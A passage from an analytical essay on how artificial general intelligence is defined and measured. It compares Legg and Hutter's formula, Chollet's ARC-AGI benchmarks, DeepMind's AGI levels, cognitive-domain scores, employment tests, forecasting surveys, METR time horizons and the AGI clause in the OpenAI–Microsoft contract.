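These tests give a pass or a fail, and they all depend on human bodies, customs or institutions. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter and Shane Legg, who had suggested the name "artificial general intelligence" to Goertzel, wanted a scale that would apply to any system. They defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, then turned the definition into a formula.

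In their set-up, an agent and an environment take turns. The agent chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1. The agent isn't told the goal and has to work it out from the rewards, much as a dog learns a trick from treats. In one example, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and gets a reward if it is right. With fair coins, it should always guess one. If the coins are heavily biased, a good agent will notice and change its guess.

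Legg and Hutter define the universal intelligence of an agent as follows:

Υ(π) = the sum, over every μ in E, of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π (pi) is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each action in light of everything that has happened so far.
- μ (mu) is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward in the same way.
- E is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
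- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some chosen computer, called the reference machine.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Every extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Υ (upsilon) is the resulting score.

The weights are necessary because there are infinitely many environments, and infinitely many equal weights cannot add up to a finite total. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. Nearly everyone continues the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits those four numbers and gives 58 next. An agent that expects simple patterns will do better on average under these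 weights.

A toy example with three environments shows how the formula works. The complexities and rewards are invented, and real environments would need much longer programs. The example compares a chess program with a simple learner that remembers its last two moves and plans two moves ahead.

| Environment | K | Weight | Chess program's reward | Simple learner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternate between two actions | 3 | 1/8 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
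| Give up a small reward now for a larger one next turn | 4 | 1/16 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Win at chess | 10 | 1/1,024 | 1 | 0 |

The chess program scores 0.1/8 + 0.1/16 + 1/1,024, or about 0.02. The learner scores 0.9/8 + 0.8/16, or about 0.16, which makes it about eight times as intelligent by this measure. Legg and Hutter likewise rank Deep Blue below a very basic learning program, because Deep Blue cannot exploit even trivial patterns outside chess. AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, is at the top of their scale. It considers every possible environment and future and picks the action with the highest expected reward.

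No computer can run AIXI or calculate the score exactly. Proving that a program is the shortest description of an environment requires ruling out every shorter program, but some of those run forever, and no general method can identify which ones. Legg and Hutter accept this and say that they offer a definition rather than a practical test. They suggest estimating the score by generating random programs and using them as environments. Legg and Veness (2011) addressed this approximation problem in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* and acknowledged that building a practical test from the definition is not straightforward.

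The choice of reference machine causes a deeper problem. On a computer with a built-in chess instruction, the chess environment takes only 2 bits to describe, while the other two take 8 and 9. The chess program's score rises to about 0.25 and the learner's falls to about 0.005, so their order reverses although neither agent has changed. Switching machines provably changes any complexity by no more than the length of a program that translates between them, but a translator of only 8 bits can change a weight by a factor of 256. Legg and Hutter expect the choice among simple machines to matter little for highly intelligent agents, though they admit that nobody has found an elegant way to make it.

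Their use of Occam's razor is also open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions across many environments but rejects the razor as a justification for the weights. The weights matter a great deal in practice. In the toy case, chess counts for less than 1% as much as alternating between two actions, and nearly everything people care about is more complicated than chess.

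Another drawback for forecasters is that nobody knows how people would score on the measure. Legg and Hutter suspected that a person might not score very highly compared with some learning programs, because so much of the brain is specialised for human senses. A machine might therefore outperform humans on this measure by being good at abstract games with symbols, long before it could do most human work.

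### Chollet's measure

Legg and Hutter deliberately left computing resources out of their definition of intelligence. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain is smaller. Their definition does favor agents that learn quickly from data, since those agents collect more reward.

François Chollet, an AI researcher, made that kind of efficiency the whole of his definition in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He objected to judging intelligence by skill because, as *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarises his point, developers can buy skill with enough training data. In simplified form, his measure is:

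intelligence = skill gained on unfamiliar tasks ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

The full version also gives more credit for tasks that differ more from those the system has met before. Prior knowledge includes anything that programmers built in. Suppose two programs reach the same standard at a new card game, one after 50 games and the other after 5 million. They would score equally on a test of skill, but by Chollet's measure the first is far more intelligent. A third program might play just as well from its first game because its programmer wrote the strategy into it. It would get no credit because it has learned nothing.

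The measure is difficult to apply to both machines and people because prior knowledge and experience are hard to quantify. A language model is trained on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, while a person has decades of experience of the physical world. Chollet's solution was ARC-AGI, a series of benchmarks made of puzzles that need very little knowledge. The puzzles rely only on ideas he considered basic to human thought, such as that objects persist, shapes can be symmetrical and some things pursue goals.

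In the first two versions, a solver saw a few pairs of coloured grids, inferred the rule that turned one grid in each pair into the other, and applied it to a new grid. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), in which the ARC Prize Foundation introduced the third version, explains how that format became less useful as a test. A developer could have a model generate similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the results, perhaps millions of times. The foundation believes that this or something like it happened, intentionally or not. Its evidence includes a test in which Google's Gemini 3 matched numbers to the colours that ARC-AGI uses, although the prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor the colours. This strongly suggests that the model had seen a lot of ARC material, though it does not prove deliberate training. Its score would then partly reflect skill gained through extensive training,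 which Chollet wanted to exclude.

### How ARC-AGI-3 works

The third version uses small games instead of fixed puzzles. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and can press a few keys, undo a move or, in some games, click on a cell. The player gets no instructions or stated goal, and has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning, then use that knowledge in later, harder levels.

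The designers kept 110 of the 135 games private so that developers could not train on them. They also tried to make each game different from the others. They treated two games as too similar if a single program could solve both and was at most half as long as the two separate solutions combined. This test is a rough, practical use of the idea behind K in Legg and Hutter's formula, since it uses program length to measure how much two games have in common.

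A player's score depends on how few actions it needs. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the AI system takes a actions, it scores (h/a)² for that level. Credit for using fewer actions than the baseline is capped. If the baseline is 10 actions, a system that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, a system that matched the baseline on the first three levels and then got stuck would score (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%.

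In *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the report on its previous competition, the foundation hoped that this would allow the first formal comparison of how efficiently humans and AI systems learn. The comparison counts only actions in the game, so a model can reason for any length of time between moves without losing credit. A typical person would also probably score below 100%. The foundation states that humans can solve 100% of the games, but it kept a game if at least two of ten members of the public finished it. The baseline for each level comes from roughly the middle player among those who completed it, which leaves out everybody who got stuck.

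When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the highest-scoring leading model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. A system that matched people on only the first level of every five-level game would score nearly 7%. But the score depended heavily on the harness. On a variant of one game, Opus 4.6 scored 0% on its own and 97.1% with a harness that researchers at Duke University had built while studying a few of the public games. On another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness.

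The foundation concludes that the model could already see the grid and use the controls, and that the harness supplied human insight which did not carry over to other games. It therefore tests models without a harness for its official results, because it reasons that a general system should not need special help with each new task. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) reports strong results for recent harnesses on the public games, but by that reasoning those results are weak evidence of generality. A harness that works on games its builders have never seen is harder to dismiss, and the gap between models and people has shrunk quickly. GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% with a standard harness within months.

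The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games in its benchmark test a small part of this ability. A system could learn the games as fast as people do and still be slow to learn how to run a meeting, which depends on knowledge that the benchmark deliberately leaves out.

### Levels of AGI

A definition like the foundation's still has a single finish line. The framework by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind divides the route into stages, with six levels of performance:

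| Level | Standard |
|---|---|
| 0. No AI | No AI involved |
| 1. Emerging | About as good as an unskilled person, or slightly better |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than all humans |

Each level applies separately to narrow and general systems. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, is a narrow system at the Virtuoso level. According to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, the general systems of around 2024 reached only "Emerging AGI". Somebody who says that AI surpassed people years ago and somebody who says that it has barely started may therefore both be right, if the first means narrow systems and the second means general ones.

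The two dimensions are linked, because how general a system is depends on the performance level chosen. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes the framework's definition of generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a target level of performance. For example, a system might be at the 95th percentile on 20 of 100 kinds of task, at the 60th on another 40 and at the 10th on the rest. It would reach the Competent level on 60 kinds but the Expert level on only 20. If "most tasks" means more than half, the system would be a Competent AGI but far from an Expert one.

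The Montreal AI Ethics Institute lists the six principles behind the framework. One is to judge a system by what it can do rather than how it works, which makes the levels easier to apply to unfamiliar designs. Another is to judge a system by its potential rather than by whether anyone has deployed it, so a company cannot delay the date of AGI by keeping a system in the laboratory.

Morris and colleagues later renamed the fourth level "Exceptional". Aguilera Briones considers it a more serious gap that the framework needs more detail on how percentiles map to levels and has no established procedure for changing the levels or choosing benchmarks. This leaves important decisions with the institution that wrote the framework, which also builds some of the systems the framework would classify.

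*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, divides cognition into ten faculties: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving and social cognition. Testers would give the same private tasks to a system and a large sample of adults under the same conditions, then report the percentage of people the system beats on each faculty.

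This gives ten percentiles and no overall score. A system above the median on all ten would be considerably better than a typical person. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. They are related, so the true share is larger, but it must still be well below half. The proposal is still mostly a plan, and Burnell and colleagues find large gaps in the existing tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

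### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) had already scored AI systems. It defines an AGI as a system that at least matches a well-educated adult in both the breadth of its mental abilities and its skill at them. Its list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by giving people many tests and grouping the ones on which the same people tend to do well. The abilities fall into ten domains worth 10 points each, and a system that scores 100 is an AGI.

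| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

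Both models have a jagged profile, with some abilities at or near the top of the scale and others at the bottom. GPT-5 gets full marks in mathematics but no points for storing new memories. Most people find the memory tasks easy. They include summarising the ending of a draft shown to them the day before and using a format that the team agreed on earlier in the week. Both models score 4 out of 10 for retrieval because they produced ideas fluently but often made up facts.

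The score rose 30 points in about two and a half years. The whole gain came from seven domains, with 10 points from images and sound, and the other three domains did not change. At the same rate the score would reach 100 in early 2029, but that would require the three to start improving just as the others reach their maximum. The score might equally well jump if someone solved the memory problem. In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues thought a score of 100 unlikely within a year.

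The figures are less exact than they look. The definition lists tasks with examples, and anyone can grade a system by hand, so two careful graders could reach different totals. The examples are all in English. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the equal weights are a choice. They also explain that a score of 100 means mastering everything on the list, not having a degree, so many graduates would presumably fall short. Burnell and colleagues criticize earlier proposals, including this one, for lacking robust comparisons with human performance. Without such a comparison, nobody can tell how many people a system with 57 points outperforms.

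The score of zero for memory also depends on what counts as the system. Developers often compensate for the weakness by putting a whole project's documents into the model's input, or by letting it search a database. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions". They argue that long inputs require a lot of computation and fail on work that takes weeks, and that searching for stored facts does not replace learning from experience.

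The practical half of this argument is persuasive, and one can test it by giving a system work that takes weeks. The rest is harder to reconcile with a definition based on tasks. If a harness saves notes and the system uses them to summarise yesterday's draft, the system has done what the task required. Burnell and colleagues would test the system with its built-in tools and give the human participants the same ones, so a system that keeps notes should be compared with people who have notebooks.

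### Two systems that both score 90

A system that gets 9 points in each of the ten domains has the same total score, 90, as a system that gets 10 points in nine domains and none for storing memories.

Suppose a company gives two AI systems, A and B, a job that lasts 20 working days. Learning the company's rules and clearing up misunderstandings takes 6 hours. System A does this once. System B starts each day with no memory of the day before, so its colleagues have to repeat the process every morning, which takes 120 hours over the whole job. If they wrote notes for it, it would know only what somebody had thought to record, and it would start to miss things once the notes outgrew what it could read at once. It could repeat a mistake on the fourth day that a colleague had corrected on the third.

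B would be better at answering a thousand unrelated mathematics questions. But the zero matters more than the total for forecasting when AI could take over a long job. Hendrycks and colleagues give a similar example of a system that scores 90 but has a form of amnesia. They recommend publishing the whole profile along with the score.

Another possible remedy is a total that is lower when the scores are uneven. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* combines its scores with a weighted geometric mean. With equal weights, this is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. If each domain's score is a fraction of 1, A gets 0.9 and B gets 0.

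This works well for B but badly for a third system, C, whose only zero is in auditory processing. C could do most written work well but would also get 0, as would a deaf mathematician. The formula treats all zeros alike, although how much a zero matters depends on the work.

### Whether generality is always relative

Majumdar (2026) argues in *The Relativity of AGI* that, under any definition, calling a system an AGI has no meaning until one specifies a set of tasks, how often each occurs, how to measure performance and what resources the system may use. A system's average performance can be high on one mix of tasks and low on another.

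Suppose a system scores 0.9 on office work and 0.2 on repair work. Its average is 0.83 if 90% of the tasks are office work, but 0.34 if only 20% are. The equal weights in *A Definition of AGI* are one such mix. Legg and Hutter tried to find a mix that did not depend on anybody's preferences, but someone still has to choose the reference machine, and their weights depend on that choice.

Majumdar is right that a claim about average performance needs a stated mix of tasks. But some comparisons hold for every mix. If a system does better than people at both office work and repair work, its average is higher whatever the proportions. The objection is therefore strongest while AI systems do better than people at some kinds of task and worse at others. It would be much weaker if a system beat people at every kind, though someone would still have to decide which kinds to include.

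He also proves that a system can lose its AGI status after an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks. How much this matters depends on what "small" means. If a tester replaces 1% of the tasks, the average score on a scale from 0 to 1 can fall by at most 0.01. A system just above a pass mark could lose the label, but it would be almost as useful as before. If the tester instead changes every task slightly, such as by rewording each question, performance could collapse, for example because the model had memorised the original wording. This second kind of fragility is a practical concern, and testers can look for it by rewording their questions, as Hendrycks and colleagues recommend.

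Majumdar also proves that no computable procedure can correctly decide, for every system, whether it is an AGI. The result resembles Rice's theorem, which says that no program can decide in general whether other programs have a given non-trivial property of behaviour. It is sound, but similar limits apply to deciding whether a program is a good spell checker, and people still test spell checkers. A finite sample of tasks can give strong evidence, though not proof, about a particular system. Majumdar infers that self-improvement makes no sense if it requires a system to certify its own generality. The Darwin Gödel Machine avoids this requirement by accepting changes based on trials.

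He objects to the term "human-level intelligence" because, he argues, people vary too much and there is no agreed set of tasks or resources for comparing them with machines. He calls the phrase a sociological comparison, not a definition. That may be a serious fault in a theory of general intelligence, but the question of when AI outperforms humans is itself a comparison with people. Forecasters can make it precise by naming the people, tasks and conditions, as Burnell and colleagues try to do.

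### Whether human tests work on machines

Even a precise comparison may measure the wrong thing. Psychologists found the domains in Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory by studying how test scores vary among people, and machine abilities may not divide up in the same way. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* notes that researchers have mostly argued about general intelligence in AI without using psychology's definition. The 2003 program that passed IQ tests lacked the other abilities that good scores indicate in people.

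There is some evidence that the abilities of language models correlate with one another. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two studies from 2024 which found that many abilities of AI systems correlate strongly with the computing power used to train them. A test score is therefore more informative about a typical model's other abilities than it was about those of the IQ program. This pattern may not hold for a model trained specially for the test.

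Some categories also fit machines badly. Language models take in text directly, while people have to see, hear or touch it, so Burnell and colleagues add text perception to their list. They expect that some parts of human cognition will turn out not to matter for machines, and that machines will have abilities no human test covers. In *What General Intelligence Requires*, Bakshi (2026) attributes the difficulty to humans being the only general intelligence available for study, which makes it hard to separate what any such system would need from what people merely happen to have.

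*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* concludes that models of human cognition are useful but not sufficient, because people usually define AGI by results. On this view, a system that reliably did a lawyer's work would not need to perform like a lawyer on a test of working memory. Supporters of human cognitive tests can reply that results alone do not show why a system fails or which tasks it will fail at next.

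Human tests are better at detecting gaps than at proving breadth, because a machine's failure is often easier to interpret than its high score. A system that cannot recall what somebody told it yesterday will have trouble with any job that requires this, however its mind is structured. Burnell and colleagues caution that researchers still need to show how much a weakness in each faculty affects practical work. Researchers could test the same systems on the ten faculties and on actual jobs, then check whether the faculty scores predict which jobs the systems can do.

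## Criteria based on work, and which humans to compare with

Some definitions of AGI are based on job performance rather than mental abilities. A system that does a paralegal's job counts, even if its memory works nothing like a paralegal's. Somebody still has to choose the jobs, the workers to compare with and the conditions, even if the question seems simpler because people already have a fair idea of what it means to do a job well.

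### Nilsson's employment test

In 2005, Nils Nilsson, one of the founding researchers of AI, proposed the best-known test of this kind. He wanted to replace the Turing test with an "employment test", in which "AI programs must be able to perform the jobs ordinarily performed by humans". The fraction of these jobs that machines could do acceptably would measure progress toward human-level AI.

A post from the Foresight Institute, a technology think tank, reproduces 22 jobs that Nilsson took from an American list of job classifications. They include computer programmer, paralegal, proofreader, dishwasher, roofer's helper, home health aide and marriage counsellor. He expected some colleagues to complain that the test was far too difficult, and replied by asking what else human-level AI could mean, since "humans do all of those things".

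At least eight of the 22 jobs are manual, so a system that can only use a computer would pass in fewer than two-thirds of them, however intelligent it was. The fraction also depends on how jobs are weighted. A list of job titles gives a geographer the same weight as a retail salesperson, although there are far more retail salespeople.

Nilsson relaxed the test by requiring only that machines be capable of automating the jobs, whether or not anybody has used them to do so. One reason was that many jobs would disappear anyway, as the manufacture of buggy whips did. Machines can pass the relaxed test years earlier, because employers may be slow to adopt a machine that already works. The date is also harder to observe, because employment statistics are no longer enough and somebody has to test the machines.

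MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) adopted Nilsson's test as a provisional definition. To make the test more precise, MIRI suggested listing economically important jobs and setting a vocational exam for each, such as the written and driving tests for an American commercial driving licence. It admitted this was a bit unfair, because probably no one could pass the exams for any long list of jobs. A system that passed them all would be an ordinary worker in each job but have the breadth of a whole workforce. MIRI argued in defence that many unusually skilled people could pass nearly all the exams if they had a lifetime to train for each, and that an AGI could presumably train itself much faster. On this view, the exams test how well a system learns as well as what it can already do.

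Vocational exams share the weakness of IQ tests, since a machine may pass without the other skills that a pass indicates in people. A machine may also do a job in an unexpected way. MIRI gives the example of a self-driving car, which a researcher in the 1960s might have taken as a sign of AGI. Google built one partly by mapping almost every road in advance with high precision. The car still gets its passengers home safely, but its use of maps matters to a forecaster who wants to know whether the same system could cope with an unmapped road or learn another job.

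Even a full pass would not mean that people had stopped working. The Foresight Institute's post applies the economist David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage. Suppose a machine can draft 10 contracts or clean 20 rooms in an hour, while a person can draft one contract or clean four rooms. The machine is faster at both. But in the time each takes to draft one contract, the machine could clean two rooms and the person four, so if machines are scarce, more gets done when they draft contracts and people clean.

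The law guarantees that people will have something to trade, but they may not earn enough from it to live on. If machines became very cheap, the price of cleaning a room would fall to the cost of having a machine do it. The post quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who wrote that technologists consider it plausible that machines will eventually do almost all jobs for less than a human subsistence wage. Whether or not the pay was enough to live on, people could still be in work long after machines had outperformed them, so employment figures are a poor guide to when that happens.

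### The wording of OpenAI's charter

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is stricter than Nilsson's criterion in that the systems have to do better than people, while Nilsson required only acceptable work. But it is less demanding about range, since the systems can fail at a large minority of the work.

"Most" could refer to jobs, working hours or wages. Suppose the work that AI does better than humans takes up 40% of all working hours but earns 55% of all wages. AI would then outperform humans at most economically valuable work as measured by wages, but not by hours. It is also unclear whether "economically valuable" covers unpaid work, such as caring for one's own children, which has obvious value but no wage.

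The charter's wording doesn't exclude physical work, but people often read it as if it did. Fortune (2025) described OpenAI's public definition as covering "cognitive tasks" that a system does as well as a human or better. That description leaves out work such as dishwashing and roofing, and it allows a system to qualify by only equalling humans. These differences could easily move the date when a system first qualifies by years.

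Other definitions set the human standard much higher. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, describes "top-human-expert-dominating AI", which must match or exceed the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. Morris and colleagues make the comparison group explicit by defining their levels of AGI with percentiles of skilled adults, but they leave the list of tasks open.

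### One system and eight standards

An invented example shows how these choices affect the verdict. The table scores one AI system and three kinds of people out of 100 for the average quality of their work on five tasks. The last column shows how often the system produces something usable when working alone.

| Task | System | Median adult | Median professional | Best person | Is the system cheaper than a professional? | Usable results |
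|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translate a contract | 90 | 10 | 80 | 97 | Yes | 95% |
| Fix a software bug | 85 | 5 | 70 | 95 | Yes | 70% |
| Settle a complaint by phone | 75 | 60 | 70 | 92 | No | 90% |
| Plan a conference | 55 | 45 | 75 | 95 | Yes | 50% |
| Clean a hotel room | 20 | 70 | 85 | 98 | No | 5% |

Here are eight ways to decide whether the system outperforms humans.

| Standard | Tasks on which the system meets it | Verdict |
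|---|---|---|
| Better than the median adult at most tasks | 4 of 5 | Yes |
| Better than the median adult at every task | 4 of 5 | No |
| Better than the median adult at every task that isn't physical | 4 of 4 | Yes |
| Better than the median professional at most tasks | 3 of 5 | Yes |
| Better than the median professional at most tasks, and cheaper | 2 of 5 | No |
| Better than the median professional at most tasks, with usable results at least 80% of the time | 2 of 5 | No |
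| The same, but a person checks each result and can order one retry | 3 of 5 | Yes |
| Better than the best person at most tasks | 0 of 5 | No |

The system is the same in every row. The retry changes the verdict because of the software bug. If each attempt has a 70% chance of producing a usable fix, two attempts will produce one 91% of the time, assuming the checker never makes a mistake and the attempts don't fail for the same reason. The cost should also include the checker's wages, and a system that needs a checker is hardly "highly autonomous".

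The most useful standard depends on the task. Beating the median adult at translating contracts means very little, because most adults can't translate contracts and nobody hires them to do it. Professionals are the better comparison for tasks that require training, if the question is whether AI could do the work. The median adult is a sensible choice for tasks that nearly everyone does, such as following directions or remembering an appointment.

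The reliability requirement should also apply to people. An 80% threshold is arbitrary, and it would be odd to fail a machine for making mistakes at the same rate as the professionals it might replace. The severity of the mistakes matters most. A conference planner who books the wrong week does far more damage than one who books the wrong caterer, but a simple success rate counts both as failures.

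### Sixty-nine years between two questions

The research group AI Impacts chose strict standards for its surveys of AI researchers. "High-level machine intelligence" means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labour" means that they can do the same for every occupation. Sarma and colleagues give the median dates by which respondents thought each milestone had a 50% chance of happening.

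| Survey | High-level machine intelligence | Full automation of labour | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

If an occupation is just a set of tasks, full automation should come no later than high-level machine intelligence, yet its median forecast is later. At least one of the two medians therefore cannot be a considered forecast of the event that the question defined.

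Sarma and colleagues explain the gap by saying that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. Deployment can be slow, and they cite research showing that productivity across the American factory sector took two to four decades to rise after factories first used electricity. But the survey asked respondents to think about what would be feasible, not what employers would adopt, so this explanation works only if many of them thought about adoption anyway.

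Respondents may also have thought of a job as more than a collection of tasks. A nurse gives injections and fills in charts, but also notices that a patient has gone quiet and decides what to do first. If respondents left such things out when they considered "every task" but included them when they considered "every occupation", that would help explain the later date for occupations.

The phrasing probably had some effect too. According to Sarma and colleagues, changes of framing can move the answers by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. Framing should make no difference, so a shift this large suggests that respondents don't have a fixed date in mind. It is still much smaller than the 69-year gap between the two medians. The medians can't show how much each explanation contributes to that gap.

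Specialists can lose track of the wording as well. Sarma and colleagues describe high-level machine intelligence in one place as machines that outperform humans at every task. Elsewhere they describe it as the ability to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", a definition that Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom used in an earlier survey. This replaces "every" with "most" and "better" with "at least as well", and drops the condition about cost. (Language models wrote most of the report's prose, under the direction of researchers who checked it. The slip is just as easy for a person to make.)

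### What newer forecasts predict

As of early 2026, Sarma and colleagues knew of no large survey of AI researchers since the one in 2023. Other forecasts had moved to much earlier dates. On Metaculus, a website that combines many volunteers' predictions, the median date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026.

Metaculus has to be able to declare a question settled, so it defines a weaker and a stronger version of AGI by concrete, checkable criteria. These include robotics in some cases, and they require one unified system, so a collection of specialised programs would not count. Sarma and colleagues note that the criteria are easier to meet than many common definitions of AGI, which probably makes the forecast dates earlier than those in surveys.

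The 14-year gap between Metaculus's 2033 and the survey's 2047 is therefore hard to interpret. The two forecasts use different criteria and different participants, and the survey is more than two years older. Its age alone could have a large effect, since the survey's median moved by 13 years between 2022 and 2023.

Models based on computing power show a similar shift. Ajeya Cotra's *Biological Anchors* report estimates when computers will be powerful enough to train a system comparable to the human brain. Her median estimate in 2020 was about 2050, while later versions with updated trends give dates around 2030. According to Sarma and colleagues, some leaders of AI companies expected AGI within one to four years.

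Sarma and colleagues consider the forecasts' shared direction more informative than any single date. This is reasonable, though the methods are less independent than they look. The forecasters read one another's work and saw the same surprisingly capable models come out, so an error in interpreting those models could affect all the forecasts.

Earlier research on a small dataset found that forecasters tend to put AGI 15 to 25 years away, no matter when they make the forecast. The 2023 survey fits that pattern, with a median 24 years ahead. In early 2026, the Metaculus median was only about seven years ahead, so the shift is hard to dismiss as habit.

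Better definitions would remove only part of the disagreement. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how likely it was that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are seven mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar prize, and few questions about AI progress can be settled as clearly as whether one has been solved. One quarter of the experts gave a probability of 81%, and another quarter gave 30%. Both groups presumably understood the question the same way but expected very different progress.

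### Time horizons

METR measures progress by the length of the tasks a system can complete, which it calls the time horizon, so it doesn't have to estimate what fraction of all work the system can do.

1. Skilled people do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and METR records how long they take.
2. An AI agent attempts the same tasks.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time people needed.
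4. The 50% time horizon is the length of task at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success. The 80% horizon is the length at which it gives an 80% chance.

In December 2025, METR estimated a 50% time horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic has since surpassed several times. This means that the model was estimated to succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person nearly five hours. The model might finish such a task in minutes, and it also fails some short tasks.

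The 80% horizon is always shorter, because success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. How much shorter depends on the steepness of the curve. Suppose two models both have a 50% horizon of five hours. In model A, the odds of success rise fourfold each time the task becomes ten times shorter. In model B, they rise fourfold each time the task becomes half as long. (The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so 50% is odds of 1 and 80% is odds of 4.)

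| Required success rate | Horizon of model A | Horizon of model B |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 hours | 5 hours |
| 80% | 30 minutes | 2.5 hours |
| 90% | 8 minutes | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 99% | 9 seconds | 30 minutes |

Model B would be far more useful than model A to someone who needed reliable work without supervision, though a headline that gave only the 50% figure would make them look equally capable. The lowest figure for model A shouldn't be taken literally, because a few failures have little to do with task length, such as those caused by a misread instruction, and near 99% reliability these can matter more than the curve.

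The success rate a system needs depends on how easy its work is to check. If software can test the result, a 50% success rate is often good enough, because three independent attempts have an 87.5% chance of producing at least one that works. If a mistake is expensive and hard to notice, as in a contract, even 90% may be too low.

The choice of success rate also changes the date of any forecast based on time horizons. If horizons doubled every six months, model A's successors would take about 20 months to reach an 80% horizon of five hours. Sarma and colleagues propose that governments reconsider forecasts of late AGI once systems can complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own. They don't specify a success rate, so two officials could disagree for a year or more about whether systems had reached that point.

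Time horizons are weak evidence of breadth, because METR's figures mostly concern software, where tasks have clear instructions and checkable results. A model could have a horizon of several weeks on such tasks and still be unable to plan a conference, which depends on phone calls, other people's moods and decisions that nobody can mark right or wrong. A long horizon in one field is useful evidence of how well a system sustains its work, but a forecast about general systems also needs measurements from other fields.

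### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

Forecasters can disagree about the definition of AGI for years without settling it, but OpenAI and Microsoft had billions of dollars depending on the definition in their contract.

When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" and that Microsoft would be its preferred partner for selling them. Their contract became public years later as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. According to Techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the 36-page contract defines AGI in nearly the same words as OpenAI's charter, as a system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work.

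VentureBeat reported that the six board members of OpenAI's original non-profit would decide when the company had "attained AGI", and that Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms covered only technology from before that point. The board's decision could therefore deny Microsoft access to technology it had paid to develop.

Every ambiguous phrase in the charter became a possible cause of legal dispute. Microsoft could have argued that a system with no body cannot do most economically valuable work, and OpenAI could have replied that most of the value lies in office work. Both readings are defensible, and each company would have had a strong financial reason to prefer its own, whereas a forecaster who chooses a loose definition risks only some embarrassment.

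The power to declare AGI was valuable to OpenAI even if it never used it. Fortune reported that Microsoft worried about a premature declaration and that observers thought OpenAI might use the clause as leverage to change the terms. According to Wall Street Journal sources cited by Futurism, some Microsoft executives had considered the clause "arbitrary and unenforceable" from the beginning. Microsoft accepted it because the company was far behind in AI in 2019. OpenAI executives had reportedly discussed declaring AGI on the basis of a coding agent that was better than an advanced human programmer. Programming is a single occupation, so this would have been a very loose reading of "most economically valuable work".

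In 2023, the companies reportedly tried to make the threshold measurable by adding a condition. According to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, which relays a report by The Information, the systems also had to be able to generate the maximum returns owed to OpenAI's early investors, about $100 billion. OpenAI was losing money at the time and did not expect an annual profit until 2029.

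Profit is easier to measure than generality, but it is a poor measure of general ability. A system that could only design drugs might earn $100 billion if the drugs were very successful, while a system that could do any job might earn much less if competitors had one too and prices fell. The condition was also less objective than it seemed, because it referred to the ability to generate the returns, not to money already received, so somebody would have had to judge a profit forecast.

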